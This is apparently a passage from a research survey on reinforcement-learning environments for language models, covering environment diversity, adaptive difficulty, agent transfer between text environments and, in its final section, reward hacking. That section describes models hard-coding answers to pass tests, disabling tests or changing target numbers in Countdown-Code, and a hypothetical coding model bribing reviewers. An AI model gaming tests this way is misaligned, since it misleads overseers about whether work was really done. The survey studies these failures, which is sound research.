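The researchers wrote 400 such environments by hand, drawing on programming competitions, mathematics, logic puzzles and classic computing problems. Many use problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. The integration environment, for example, makes up a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The verifier only has to differentiate the model's answer to check it.

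They set aside 50 randomly chosen environments and generated 50 problems from each, making a test of 2,500 problems. They then trained models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining environments. Each set contained all the smaller ones, and the training set-up was otherwise identical. Each update uses 128 problems, so 400 updates, for example, use 51,200. The last column shows the average number of training problems from each environment.

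| Environments in training | What the set contains | Problems per environment in 400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication | 51,200 |
| 4 | Also division, sorting and a number game | 12,800 |
| 16 | Also 12 others, such as finding shortest paths | 3,200 |
| 256 | Also 240 others | 200 |

The four models trained this way were the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and three models with 1.5 billion parameters, two of which had already undergone reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. For all four, accuracy on the held-out environments rose with each larger set. Zeng and colleagues plot these accuracies as curves without listing the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. A single environment produces unlimited problems, so the models that trained on multiplication alone lacked variety rather than quantity.

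Zeng and colleagues used only one sequence of sets, and the smallest sets were mostly arithmetic. A different four environments might have done better or worse. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *InternBootcamp*, guarded against this by choosing sets of 8, 32, 128 and 512 kinds of task at random from a pool of 704. They also repeated the smallest experiment with four different sets and averaged the results. They too report consistent gains from adding kinds of task. But their test could include kinds that the model had trained on, because they removed only identical problems. Their gains may therefore mix progress on familiar kinds with progress on new ones.

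### How far the comparison with Procgen goes

Zeng and colleagues write that their result echoes the Procgen findings, but they varied the number of games, not the number of levels. Their models trained on unlimited levels of each game and were tested on new games. A model trained only on multiplication had unlimited levels, which worked best for Procgen agents, but it did worst on unfamiliar environments.

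The reasons for failure differ too. A CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels does badly on new ones largely because it has memorized routes. The multiplication model rarely gets the same problem twice once the numbers are long, so it has little to memorize. It may become very good at multiplication and still gain little skill at anything else.

What the experiments share is a statistical pattern: a learner that has sampled more of a distribution does better on fresh samples from it. In the PAC-Bayes bound, n counts independent draws. If the question is how well a model will do in a new environment, each environment is one draw, and a million multiplication problems still count as one. Suppose a researcher picks environments at random from a larger pool, and training changes the model by 50 nats, the smaller of the two changes in the earlier example. The bound then gives

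- 16 environments: gap ≤ 1.36
- 256 environments: gap ≤ 0.34
- about 3,000 environments: gap ≤ 0.1

The first limit guarantees nothing, and the bound is probably as pessimistic here as it was for individual problems. But adding more problems from the same 16 environments, however many, would not improve that limit.

An experiment with game agents can separate the kinds of variety more cleanly. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) introduces Banyan, a generated domain in which researchers can vary the layout, the particular task and the structure of tasks independently. Greater task diversity helped agents carry skills over to new sets of tasks but, as the title indicates, made continual learning harder.

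### Difficulty that follows the model

Every environment in the experiment with nested sets adjusted its difficulty to the model. For sorting, difficulty d means a list of roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, or 3 numbers at difficulty 0, 8 at difficulty 10 and 20 at difficulty 20. Training starts at difficulty 0. Once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the highest level in use, the program checks its accuracy there and raises the highest level by one if at least 90 per cent of the attempts were correct. New problems come evenly from the top four levels, so the easiest lists gradually disappear.

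A threshold of 90 per cent may seem to leave little to learn, since GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which all attempts earn the same reward. But the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the share of problems with both successes and failures is

1 − s^16 − (1 − s)^16

This is 81 per cent when s is 0.9, but 15 per cent when s is 0.99 or 0.01. A model that succeeds on nine attempts in ten therefore still learns from most problems, while one that almost always succeeds or almost always fails learns from few.

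Zeng and colleagues compared the rule with three fixed ranges of difficulty, training Qwen2.5-7B on sorting alone and on multiplication alone:

- With difficulties 0 to 1, the model soon mastered everything, and the share of useful problems fell to zero.
- With difficulties 0 to 100, useful problems remained but were scarce. For sorting, the formula gives lists of more than 40,000 numbers at the top of this range, far too long for the model's limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.
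- With difficulties 0 to 20, the range matched the one they used to test the model on that environment, an advantage that a developer would not normally have. Adaptive difficulty still did as well or better.

Choosing a difficulty range by hand is impractical with hundreds of environments, because difficulty 5 may be trivial in one and impossible in another. When the models trained on all 256 environments together, the difficulty ceilings after 400 updates ranged from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of these levels, but models trained on it consistently did worse.

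Adaptive difficulty also complicates the comparison between sets of environments. A model that trains only on multiplication has far more time to progress to long numbers, while a model that trains on 256 environments stays at lower difficulty levels in each. The held-out problems had difficulties from 0 to 4, so part of the larger sets' advantage could come from practising at levels closer to those in the test. However, difficulty levels are not equivalent across environments, and Zeng and colleagues did not examine this possibility.

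Xu and colleagues combine adaptive difficulty with a changing selection of environments. They automatically converted programming problems into 2,739 environments and kept 64 in use at a time. They also lower the difficulty when accuracy falls below a target. If an environment's difficulty has not risen over the last ten updates, they return it to the pool for later use and replace it with another. The model then trains on a different kind of problem, at least for a while, instead of more of the same. They report better results than other training methods on a comparable budget.

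### A model that had stopped improving

ProRL-1.5B-v2, one of the four models, had already received more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic, science and following instructions. Another 3,600 GPU-hours of training on that collection raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by only 0.49 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues instead trained the model on all 400 of their environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours, and the average rose by 3.37 points.

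Other people wrote the six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, programming and logic, so the gain is not confined to puzzles in the researchers' own style. But variety may not explain the gain. The new training also adapted the difficulty of its problems, and almost any new material might have worked better than a collection the model had already exhausted.

A second comparison avoids the last problem by starting from a model without any reinforcement learning on reasoning. Training on the 400 environments beat the same amount of training on DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems, by about 2 points on average. The advantage was clearest in programming and logic, where one would expect mathematics problems to help less. The two were about equal on AIME.

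### One kind of coding problem or four

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) more directly compared the two ways of spending a fixed budget in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*. They first trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and then on 81,000. In both cases the gains levelled off early, and the extra 56,000 problems added little.

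Adding 20,000 generated problems to the original 25,000 worked better on most coding measures than using all 81,000 real ones, with the same amount of training. A stronger language model wrote the generated problems, inspired by pieces of existing code. Like contest problems, they required a program, but they presented the task in a different format.

The researchers then used four environments built around short functions. Take a function that doubles a number and adds one:

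- In induction, the model sees a description and examples, such as 2 → 5 and 5 → 11, and has to write the function.
- In deduction, it sees the function and the input 5, and has to work out the output, 11.
- In abduction, it sees the function and the output 11, and has to find an input that produces it.
- In fuzzing, it sees the function and a test, such as "the result is always larger than the input", and has to find a valid input that fails the test. Here, −1 works, because the result is also −1.

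One group of Qwen3-8B models trained on 20,000 induction problems, and another trained on 5,000 problems from each of the four environments. The second group did significantly better on mathematics benchmarks, which neither group had trained on. On new programming problems, the main task, the second group was slightly less accurate with a single attempt but solved more problems at least once in ten attempts.

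The experiment does not show that variety itself produced the benefit. Deduction and abduction require the model to calculate step by step, which is closer to school mathematics than writing a program is. A model trained on 20,000 deduction problems might have improved just as much in mathematics. Sancaktar and colleagues did not report that comparison, and they suggest that different environments may help with different skills.

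Differences in difficulty could also matter. In a separate test, the researchers trained models on 3,036 problems of a single difficulty, judged by how often a strong model solved them. Models trained on easy problems (solved 81 to 91 per cent of the time) improved quickly at first. Those trained on medium problems (41 to 59 per cent) did as well or better overall and improved more on the harder test problems. Those trained on hard problems (5 to 16 per cent) learned slowly because they seldom earned any reward. The induction problems were mostly easy, and models trained on them alone got better at easy test problems but worse at medium ones. Models trained on all four environments did not show this pattern. The researchers say the comparison fixed the total number of problems but not their difficulty, so the mix may have helped partly because it contained fewer problems that were too easy.

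Sancaktar and colleagues also tested whether closely related problems help more than unrelated ones. They built 1,012 chains of three problems on the same theme. One chain began with the angle between two compass bearings, went on to the smallest sector that covers a list of bearings, and ended with the same calculation for every point in a network. Models trained on these chains solved more of the medium and hard training problems than models trained on unrelated problems of equal difficulty, but the difference on the benchmarks was marginal. Easier versions of a hard problem can help a model learn that problem without teaching it much that carries over to other problems.

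### Which generators, and how good they are

The number of generators in a collection is a poor guide to its value. Sileo and colleagues compared their 50 generators with Reasoning Gym, an earlier collection of about 100, and SynLogic, a collection of logic tasks. They used supervised training, in which the model sees the correct answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and instructions, replacing a fifth of this material with generated problems. The table gives the average scores from five runs.

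| Generated problems added | DROP (reading and arithmetic) | LogiQA (logic) | BBH (algorithmic tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 41.6 |

Reasoning Core had the highest score in each column with about half as many generators as Reasoning Gym. But Sileo and colleagues designed its short answers for supervised training, whereas the other two collections were designed with reinforcement learning in mind. The only reinforcement learning comparison also favoured Reasoning Core, but the researchers ran it once and call it illustrative. In the Reasoning Gym run, the model scored worse on a general knowledge test after training than before, which suggests that something went wrong.

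Comparisons within Reasoning Gym are more informative. Sileo and colleagues kept only the 50 generators that had helped most on a development test. The shorter list improved the LogiQA result but did worse than the full collection on most other tests. Dropping generators may have removed useful variety, or the development test may have been a poor guide to usefulness. The second explanation has some support, because when the researchers ranked the generators by usefulness for two small models, the rankings agreed on only about 70 per cent of pairs.

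They also found that a small model's other skills improved no more from generators on which it earned almost full reward than from generators on which it did moderately well. Mastering one kind of problem seems to add little to other skills, which fits the results of the models trained only on multiplication.

The measured benefit of training on more kinds of problem can be small. In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on optimization problems such as planning the shortest route through a set of cities. The model averaged 50.4 on unrelated benchmarks before training, 53.0 after training on three types of problem and 53.6 after training on ten, although they conclude that variety of tasks drives generalization more than the amount of data. Changing the reward made a larger difference, as the average after training on all ten types was only 51.1 when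 the reward depended on whether a solution was valid and not on how good it was.

Results from tool-using agents also point to modest gains from more varied environments. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), spreading 3,000 recorded computer-use sessions over 80 environments instead of 10 improved the models modestly, though they learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that going from 50 to 75 tool environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the second step added only 10 environments, so its smaller gain does not by itself show diminishing returns from variety.

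More generators also mean more opportunities for mistakes. Sileo and colleagues found serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. One checker gave full marks to any non-empty answer, so reinforcement learning with it would reward nonsense as much as correct answers. A puzzle generator placed its inequality signs at random, so only about 6 per cent of its stored solutions obeyed all the signs shown, and supervised training on them would mostly teach wrong answers.

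Writing generators with a language model takes less work than writing them by hand but is less reliable. Zeng and colleagues found that keeping the quality high still required people. In *InternBootcamp*, a language model wrote most of the generators, and the researchers discarded those on which another model scored below 3 per cent or above 85 per cent. They inspected a sample of the rest and found that 70.6 per cent had no obvious errors, 18.8 per cent had substantive errors and 10.6 per cent were too simple. A count of several hundred environments made this way therefore probably overstates how many distinct and correct kinds of problem a model trained on them practises.

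### Small models and familiar tests

The models in the experiments that varied the number of environments had at most 8 billion parameters. The largest commercial models have had far more pretraining and have usually already trained on many environments. They may gain less from another logic puzzle because they can already solve it. They may also gain more from new environments, because they can learn from harder kinds of problem that a small model can't solve. These experiments don't show which is true.

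Held-out environments can also be similar to the training environments. The same team wrote all 400 of Zeng and colleagues' environments, with similar instructions and checkers. The 50 held-out ones include CountdownClose, and the set of 256 includes CountdownEqual. Judging by their names, both are versions of the game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The researchers also held out a problem about choosing non-adjacent points in a tree but trained models on one about choosing non-adjacent cells in a grid.

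Larger training sets are more likely to contain such relatives. Suppose that each held-out environment has exactly one close relative among the 350 others. A random set of 16 would include it about 5 per cent of the time, and a random set of 256 about 73 per cent. Accuracy on the held-out problems could then rise with the number of training environments even if models transferred skills only between close relatives. In this respect the Procgen comparison holds better than it first appears, because a close variant of a familiar puzzle is somewhere between a new level and a new game.

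Tests written by other people are a better safeguard, and they show gains from broader training, though with weaker comparisons. The Meta researchers used MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which Qwen models may have partly memorized. But a Llama model also did better on these tests after training on 20,000 problems from the four environments than after training on 25,000 real contest problems. Memorization is unlikely to explain that gain, since Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that Llama had memorized these questions.

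## Text interfaces and long agent tasks

In all 400 puzzle environments that Zeng and colleagues built, the model read a question, wrote one answer and received a score. Companies also train language models as agents, which take an action, see the result and choose the next action. For an agent, a new environment can bring new commands and new kinds of response as well as a new subject. Unlike in Procgen, the prompt explains the environment in words, and a single task can call for many different decisions. Both differences could reduce the number of environments or tasks a model needs.

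### Reading an interface

All 16 Procgen games show the agent a 64 × 64 image and accept the same 15 actions, though in some games a few of the actions do nothing. Cobbe and colleagues chose one format so that a single training program could run every game. Despite the shared format, an agent in an unfamiliar game has to learn by trial what each action does and which shapes are dangerous.

A language model starts a task with a text description. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the commands include "open", "heat" and "clean", and one task is to heat a tomato and throw it away. A model trained on text about kitchens can guess that the tomato is in the fridge and that heating it takes a microwave, before it has earned any reward in ALFWorld.

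*AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng et al., 2026) uses simulated farms to study what happens when the interface changes. Every few simulated days, the agent decides whether to fertilize or irrigate, based on 15 measurements and a menu of 17 actions. If four of the measurements are withheld, or the menu is cut to five actions, a conventional neural network cannot run at all, because its input or output layer no longer fits. A designer can partly avoid this by giving the network one long list of actions and blocking the unavailable ones, but the network still can't use actions that aren't on the list. A language model receives the measurements, the menu and the objective in every prompt, so it can always attempt the task.

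Strong models can often use a new text interface well without training in it. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave seven models a sandbox, a small simulated computer with one tool for running terminal commands, one for editing files and one for ending the task. With no training in the sandbox, GPT-5 improved its maths score from 87.8 to 97.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.6 to 92.2. The score of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 46.0 to 32.5. It took nearly twice as many turns as the stronger models and seldom used them to run a calculation or open a file. The stronger models had probably used similar tools in earlier training, so their gains may come as much from practice as from reading the instructions.

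### What one agent task contains

An optimal CoinRun agent takes 50 to 500 steps to finish a level, while the recorded WorkForge office tasks took about 32. Agent tasks are long because they involve a lot of text, not necessarily because they take many actions. The actions in the two settings are much less alike than the step counts. The table compares a typical CoinRun level with one attempt that Cheng and colleagues recorded, in which a model had to predict the properties of molecules from compound names.

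| Decision | CoinRun level | Chemistry question in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pit lies ahead. When to jump? | Which software can turn names into molecular structures? The model installs RDKit, a chemistry package. |
| 2 | A saw stands on the next ledge. When to jump? | RDKit won't load because it conflicts with another package. Repair it or switch? The model installs Java, which an alternative program needs. |
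| 3 | An enemy approaches. Jump now or wait? | Is the alternative, OPSIN, available? The model looks up the latest release. |
| 4 | A wall blocks the way. Where to climb? | How to install it here? The model finds a packaged copy. |
| 5 | The coin is in sight. Keep going right. | What input does it need? In turn 18, the model runs OPSIN on a file of names and gets a structure. |

The CoinRun decisions mostly exercise one skill, timing a jump, so practice on one pit helps with the next. Each decision in the chemistry task needs different knowledge. *TerminalWorld* (2026) contains 1,530 tasks taken from real terminal work, and their reference solutions use 1,280 distinct commands. A thousand terminal tasks can therefore vary far more than a thousand CoinRun levels.

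The extra decisions do not bring extra feedback, however. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, trained agents on terminal tasks of up to 16 turns and gave a reward only if the final result passed every test. Suppose an agent makes 16 decisions, gets each one right 90 per cent of the time and cannot repair a mistake. It then succeeds in

0.9^16 ≈ 0.19

of its attempts, or about 3 per cent if it gets each decision right 80 per cent of the time. Most failed attempts would consist largely of good decisions, but the single reward at the end does not identify the bad one. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so their chances are better than this.

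Many generated tasks also contain fewer decisions than their length suggests. Renaming 200 files takes 200 operations, but an agent can write one script that does them all. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's work, which is the number of operations, from its depth, which is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the last output before choosing its next commands. They estimated depth by telling agents how many turns they had, from 1 to 80, and recording the smallest limit under which either of two models succeeded.

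One study examined 734 tasks from six collections, four generated automatically and two curated by people. Of the generated tasks that the two models could solve, 94 per cent took no more than three turns. In many of them, the agent wrote every command in its first turn and never read any output. These estimates depend on how well the models combine commands, and they leave out tasks that neither model solved.

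Surprises in real software make a task deeper, as the package conflict did in the chemistry task. Huang and colleagues built 105 tasks around such surprises, and each of the six current models they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed fewer than half. One of these tasks may be worth many CoinRun levels as training material, while a task that one script can finish is closer to a single maths question.

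### Practice in one environment, tests in four others

If a model could read its way into any new interface, practice in one text environment should help in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in five environments:

- WebShop, an online shop where the agent searches and clicks to find a product that fits a description (3,930 training tasks)
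- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine (4,000)
- TextCraft, where it makes items from the game Minecraft (444)
- ALFWorld (2,420)
- BabyAI, a grid world where it finds and moves objects (810)

Each agent was trained in one environment and then tested in all five. The table gives the change in its score from before training, in percentage points.

| Trained in | 3B, same environment | 3B, average of the other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, average of the other four |
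|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Before this training, the 7B model averaged 37 per cent across the five environments, a score that came from pretraining, fine-tuning and reading the prompt. Practice in a different environment raised the average only to 41 per cent, while practice in the same environment raised it to 79. The test sets had between 90 and 400 tasks, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

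By contrast, skills carried over well within an environment. Xi and colleagues divided each set of tasks into easy and hard according to how often the 7B model solved them before training. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 per cent. They recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, although this order gave the best overall score in only five of their ten comparisons. In TextCraft, training on just 444 tasks raised the 7B model's score on new tasks from 34 to 81 per cent.

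The largest loss came from training on BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. This training cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3 per cent. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent depended on the list and struggled to choose valid actions without it. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 per cent, so dependence on the list cannot fully explain the loss. Training can still make a model less able to handle changes to its interface. The Flan-T5 agent that Carta and colleagues trained in a similar world failed when they replaced its commands with synonyms.

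Similar interfaces helped transfer. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, because both environments reward good searching. Before this training, the model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, but afterwards it searched for the key details. Training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points.

Almost all the agents improved in TextCraft and BabyAI, which Xi and colleagues attribute to how little background knowledge these environments require. In their survey, Luo and colleagues describe a related pattern in which skills transfer well among maths, code and science, which pretraining covers heavily, but hardly at all to abstract logic. Transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA was harder. ALFWorld requires exact commands and answers every invalid one with "Nothing happens", which does not help a model that can read the word "heat" find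 the wording that works. *State2State* (2026) likewise reports limited transfer to ALFWorld from reinforcement learning on the human-written tasks of ScienceWorld, another text environment.

Xi and colleagues then trained 7B agents in two environments, one after the other. The agents mostly kept their earlier skill. After moving from WebShop to TextCraft, for example, an agent scored 86.3 per cent in WebShop, down from 86.5, and did slightly better in TextCraft than an agent trained only there. Training in a second environment barely improved transfer to the remaining three. The average gain in those three, calculated from the scores for all 20 ordered pairs, was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment.

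Results varied widely around the average. Scores in the three environments left out of training rose by 15 points after training on ALFWorld and then SearchQA, but fell by 5 after training on ALFWorld and then WebShop. Training on all five environments, either mixed together or in sequence, produced agents that did well in all of them, but there was no sixth environment to test whether the broader training helped in a new one.

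### Changing one part of the interface at a time

The five environments differ in subject, commands, feedback and strictness all at once, so Xi and colleagues' explanations for particular gains and losses are hard to check. Gui and colleagues changed one part at a time while training Qwen3-4B to manage simulated crops. When they changed the measurements, the model coped only if the new set still included those that mattered for its decisions. Its results with new menus fit the idea that the training menus must between them cover the actions on offer. A model trained only to maximize yield, and allowed to reason before acting, also improved on objectives it had not trained on, such as saving water. (How reliably models pursue the objective in their instructions is a separate question.)

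The researchers also moved the model between three crop simulators, which changed both the prompt and how the crops responded. Practice in one simulator mostly made the model worse in the other two. Training on a mixture that included every component of the test tasks, but never in the tested combination, worked better. In one simulator, this model achieved about 86 per cent of the gain of a specialist trained on the test combination. In the other two, it fell short of the specialists when the goal was profit. The model could use the prompt to recombine things it had practised, but this did not make up for a lack of practice with a simulator's crops.

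### More experience, more tasks or more rule sets

These results suggest that developers should increase the variety of rules, which is the position of *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. Zhang, Kong and colleagues add a third category, experience, to their distinction between tasks and environments, because people use "scaling environments" for all three:

- More experience means more attempts at the same tasks, like letting a CoinRun agent play its 500 levels for longer.
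- More tasks is like adding CoinRun levels.
- More environments is like adding games. The rules must differ in a way that the agent could detect.

They classify a project by its main product. A program that builds only the parts of web pages that particular tasks require counts as producing tasks, even though each page looks new. By this standard, recent projects that generate thousands of agent tasks differ in what they mainly produce.

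Gandhi and colleagues produced more tasks by having a language model write a request, such as analysing a log file, and then a container (an isolated computer system) and tests for the final result. OpenAI's o3 attempted each task 16 times, and the researchers kept those it solved at least once. This left 3,255 tasks, about half of the total. The filter removes impossible tasks, but also any that are too hard for o3.

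Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, generated new sets of tools from pieces of solutions to programming problems. In one problem, the agent has to find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list it can't see. It can look up one position at a time, so it checks the third number (9), the first (2) and the second (5), and answers 9. The collection has about 13,000 such environments with more than 80,000 starting situations, and a solution takes 44 steps on average.

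The next table compares scores, in per cent, on new material from the same generator with scores on benchmarks that other people wrote.

| Training and model | New material, before → after | Outside benchmarks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 → 53.3 | 2.2 → 3.4 |
| Gandhi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned for terminals | 42.6 → 59.0 | 1.1 → 6.7 |
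| Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 30.1 → 81.0 | 42.3 → 49.6 |

Gandhi and colleagues tested their models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an outside benchmark with 89 tasks, so the first model's gain amounts to about one task and the second's to five. The benchmark is also much harder than their own tasks, so a low score reflects difficulty as well as poor transfer. *T1* (2026), a later project on long terminal tasks, separates the two by testing on three suites chosen to measure breadth, length and difficulty. Gandhi and colleagues found that their best model kept repeating the same commands in 39 per cent of its failures. They also admit that their tasks look more like competition problems than the vague requests people make.

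Du and colleagues tested the model on 500 environments with tools it had never used, so the rise to 81 per cent is transfer to new rule sets, though from the same family. The 7B model gained only 2.8 points on their average of outside benchmarks, which covers customer-service tasks, ALFWorld and reasoning tests. Xi and colleagues' agents gained about as much from training in a single environment. On ALFWorld, however, Du and colleagues' model improved from 43.6 to 51.3 per cent, whereas training in one other environment lowered the ALFWorld score of Xi and colleagues' 7B agents by 1.4 points on average. This suggests that training in more varied environments helps transfer, but it isn't conclusive. Both studies started from the same Qwen2.5 model, but they ran ALFWorld differently, and Du and colleagues used only 50 of its problems.

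Du and colleagues did not vary the number of environments, so they cannot say how much of the gain came from having 13,000 of them. Some of the gain did not depend on reinforcement learning, since a 32B model trained to imitate 10,000 successful attempts by a stronger model reached an outside average of 47.9 per cent, close to the 49.6 per cent of the reinforcement-learning version. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, also link the breadth of a model's tool use to the variety of its training environments, and report gains on three agent benchmarks after training in simulated environments.

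Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in a single rule set, their sandbox, and still got broad gains. They used reading tasks drawn from encyclopedias, fiction, news and other general sources, and stored the documents as files that the model had to find and open. The model's maths score in the sandbox rose from 32.5 to 53.3 per cent and its chemistry score from 49.3 to 63.3. When they put the same documents directly in the prompt, the maths score reached only 37.7, so practice in using the computer mattered more than the subject. The tests took place in the same sandbox, so they show transfer to new subjects but not to new interfaces. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which already used the sandbox well, gained only 1.2 points in maths but 12.2 on questions about long documents.

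A single interface may be enough if it is general, as a terminal is. A terminal gives access to almost any program, so an agent that has learned to explore files and check its results there can use those habits on many subjects. Zhang, Kong and colleagues accept that when an agent will always work through the same stable interface, adding tasks within it may bring most of the practical benefit. They argue for more rule sets when agents must adapt to changing rules.

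Text gives a language model much of the information a Procgen agent has to learn, such as what each action is for. But it leaves out other important details, such as how exact a command must be, what an uninformative error means and how the environment responds to a choice. The small models in these studies learned these details mainly by practicing in the environment itself. Larger models probably need less practice, since the strongest ones used Cheng and colleagues' sandbox well from the start, but the studies that measured transfer between separate environments trained models with at most 72 billion parameters. For models up to that size, text reduces the number of tasks needed within an environment much more clearly than it reduces the number of environments needed.

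## Goals stated in an instruction and goals learned from reward

A CoinRun agent can only infer its goal from rewards, and on ordinary levels the rewards fit "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" equally well. A language model could read "collect the coin" at the start of each episode, and it already knows what the words mean. The instruction would still apply if a researcher moved the coin to the middle of the level. On this argument, agents ran past the moved coin because they had to guess their goal, which a model given its goal in words would not have to do.

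A reward can only reinforce what a model does, not its reasons for doing it. The instruction is part of the input, and the policy gradient strengthens whichever actions earned reward after that input. If every episode begins with "collect the coin" and the coin always lies beside the wall, a model that follows the instruction and a model that always runs right earn the same reward. Varying the instructions helps only partly. If half the episodes instead say "stay where you are" and reward standing still, a model that always runs right loses reward, but it could still learn that "collect the coin" means "run right". A model that learns this loses reward only on levels where the coin is elsewhere. In CoinRun, making 2 per cent of the levels like this made a difference.

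Unlike a game-playing agent, a language model usually does roughly what its prompt asks before reinforcement learning begins, so most of its successful attempts come from following the instruction, and training strengthens that habit. When the reward fits two goals, the model is therefore more likely to learn the intended one. How much this helps depends on the model's other habits and how often they earn reward.

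### A thousand repositories

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 software repositories, each with one fault. Every prompt says "fix the bug", and the reward is 1 if the repository's tests pass and 0 otherwise. One policy tries to repair the fault and succeeds in 60 per cent of the repositories. Another tries to make the tests pass by the easiest route, such as adding a line that returns the expected answer for the exact input a test uses. Assume that this shortcut always passes weak tests and never passes thorough ones. The table gives each policy's average reward.

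| Training repositories | Reward depends on | Policy that repairs the fault | Policy that takes the shortcut wherever tests are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with thorough tests | Visible tests | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 980 with thorough tests, 20 with weak ones | Visible tests | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| 980 with thorough tests, 20 with weak ones | Visible tests, plus hidden tests on other inputs | 0.600 | 0.588 |
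| 900 with thorough tests, 100 with weak ones | Visible tests, plus hidden tests on other inputs | 0.600 | 0.540 |

When all the tests are thorough, code that passes them also repairs the fault. The reward therefore cannot distinguish a policy that aims to repair the fault from one that aims to pass the tests, even with a million more repositories of the same kind. Adding 20 repositories with weak tests makes the two policies' rewards differ, but a reward based only on the visible tests favours the shortcut. Adding hidden tests makes the reward favour repairing the fault. Adding "do not write code for specific test inputs" to the prompt states the goal more explicitly and gives the model more to follow, but it does not change any number in the table.

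The hidden tests change the average reward by only 0.012, and learning from rarely moved coins was slow for the same reason. A few repositories whose hidden tests separate repairs from shortcuts may still be enough, because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. If three of eight attempts at a weakly tested repository repair the fault and five take the shortcut, the repairs receive an advantage of about +1.3 and the shortcuts about −0.8, which is as strong a signal as on any other repository. But if all eight take the shortcut, all eight fail and the model learns nothing. A model that usually tries an honest repair should therefore need fewer of these repositories than one that habitually takes shortcuts.

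In 2022, Shah and colleagues described a version of this problem with human reviewers in place of tests. In their hypothetical, a coding model learns to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its changes. As long as writing useful code is the best way to do that, nothing in training distinguishes this goal from the intended one. A far more capable model might find that bribing reviewers with stolen money works better. The researchers called the story quite implausible as told, but knew of no technical reason why such an outcome couldn't happen.

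*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn to cheat when cheating is easy. Each model received one file with an arithmetic puzzle, which required combining given numbers to reach a target, and another file that tested the answer. The model could change both. The training reward depended mainly on whether the test passed, while the researchers checked the arithmetic separately. Only two of the eight models they trained learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzles, which fits the argument that a model's initial habits favour the stated goal.

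That protection did not always last. Khalifa and colleagues took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2 per cent) in which o4-mini had cheated. Two of the models now cheated in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at their peak. One of them did so by disabling the test, while a model that had learned to cheat from reward alone changed the target number instead. Llama 3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

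### When a pattern outweighs the words

An early example of a language model following a pattern instead of its instruction involved no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues showing it evaluating an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after asking the user for their values. The prompt told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user responded. The ten samples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking at least one question.

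Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment much closer to the moved coin. They turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and trained models with GRPO on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A in one version, while its position varied in a control version. Every reward was correct in both. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

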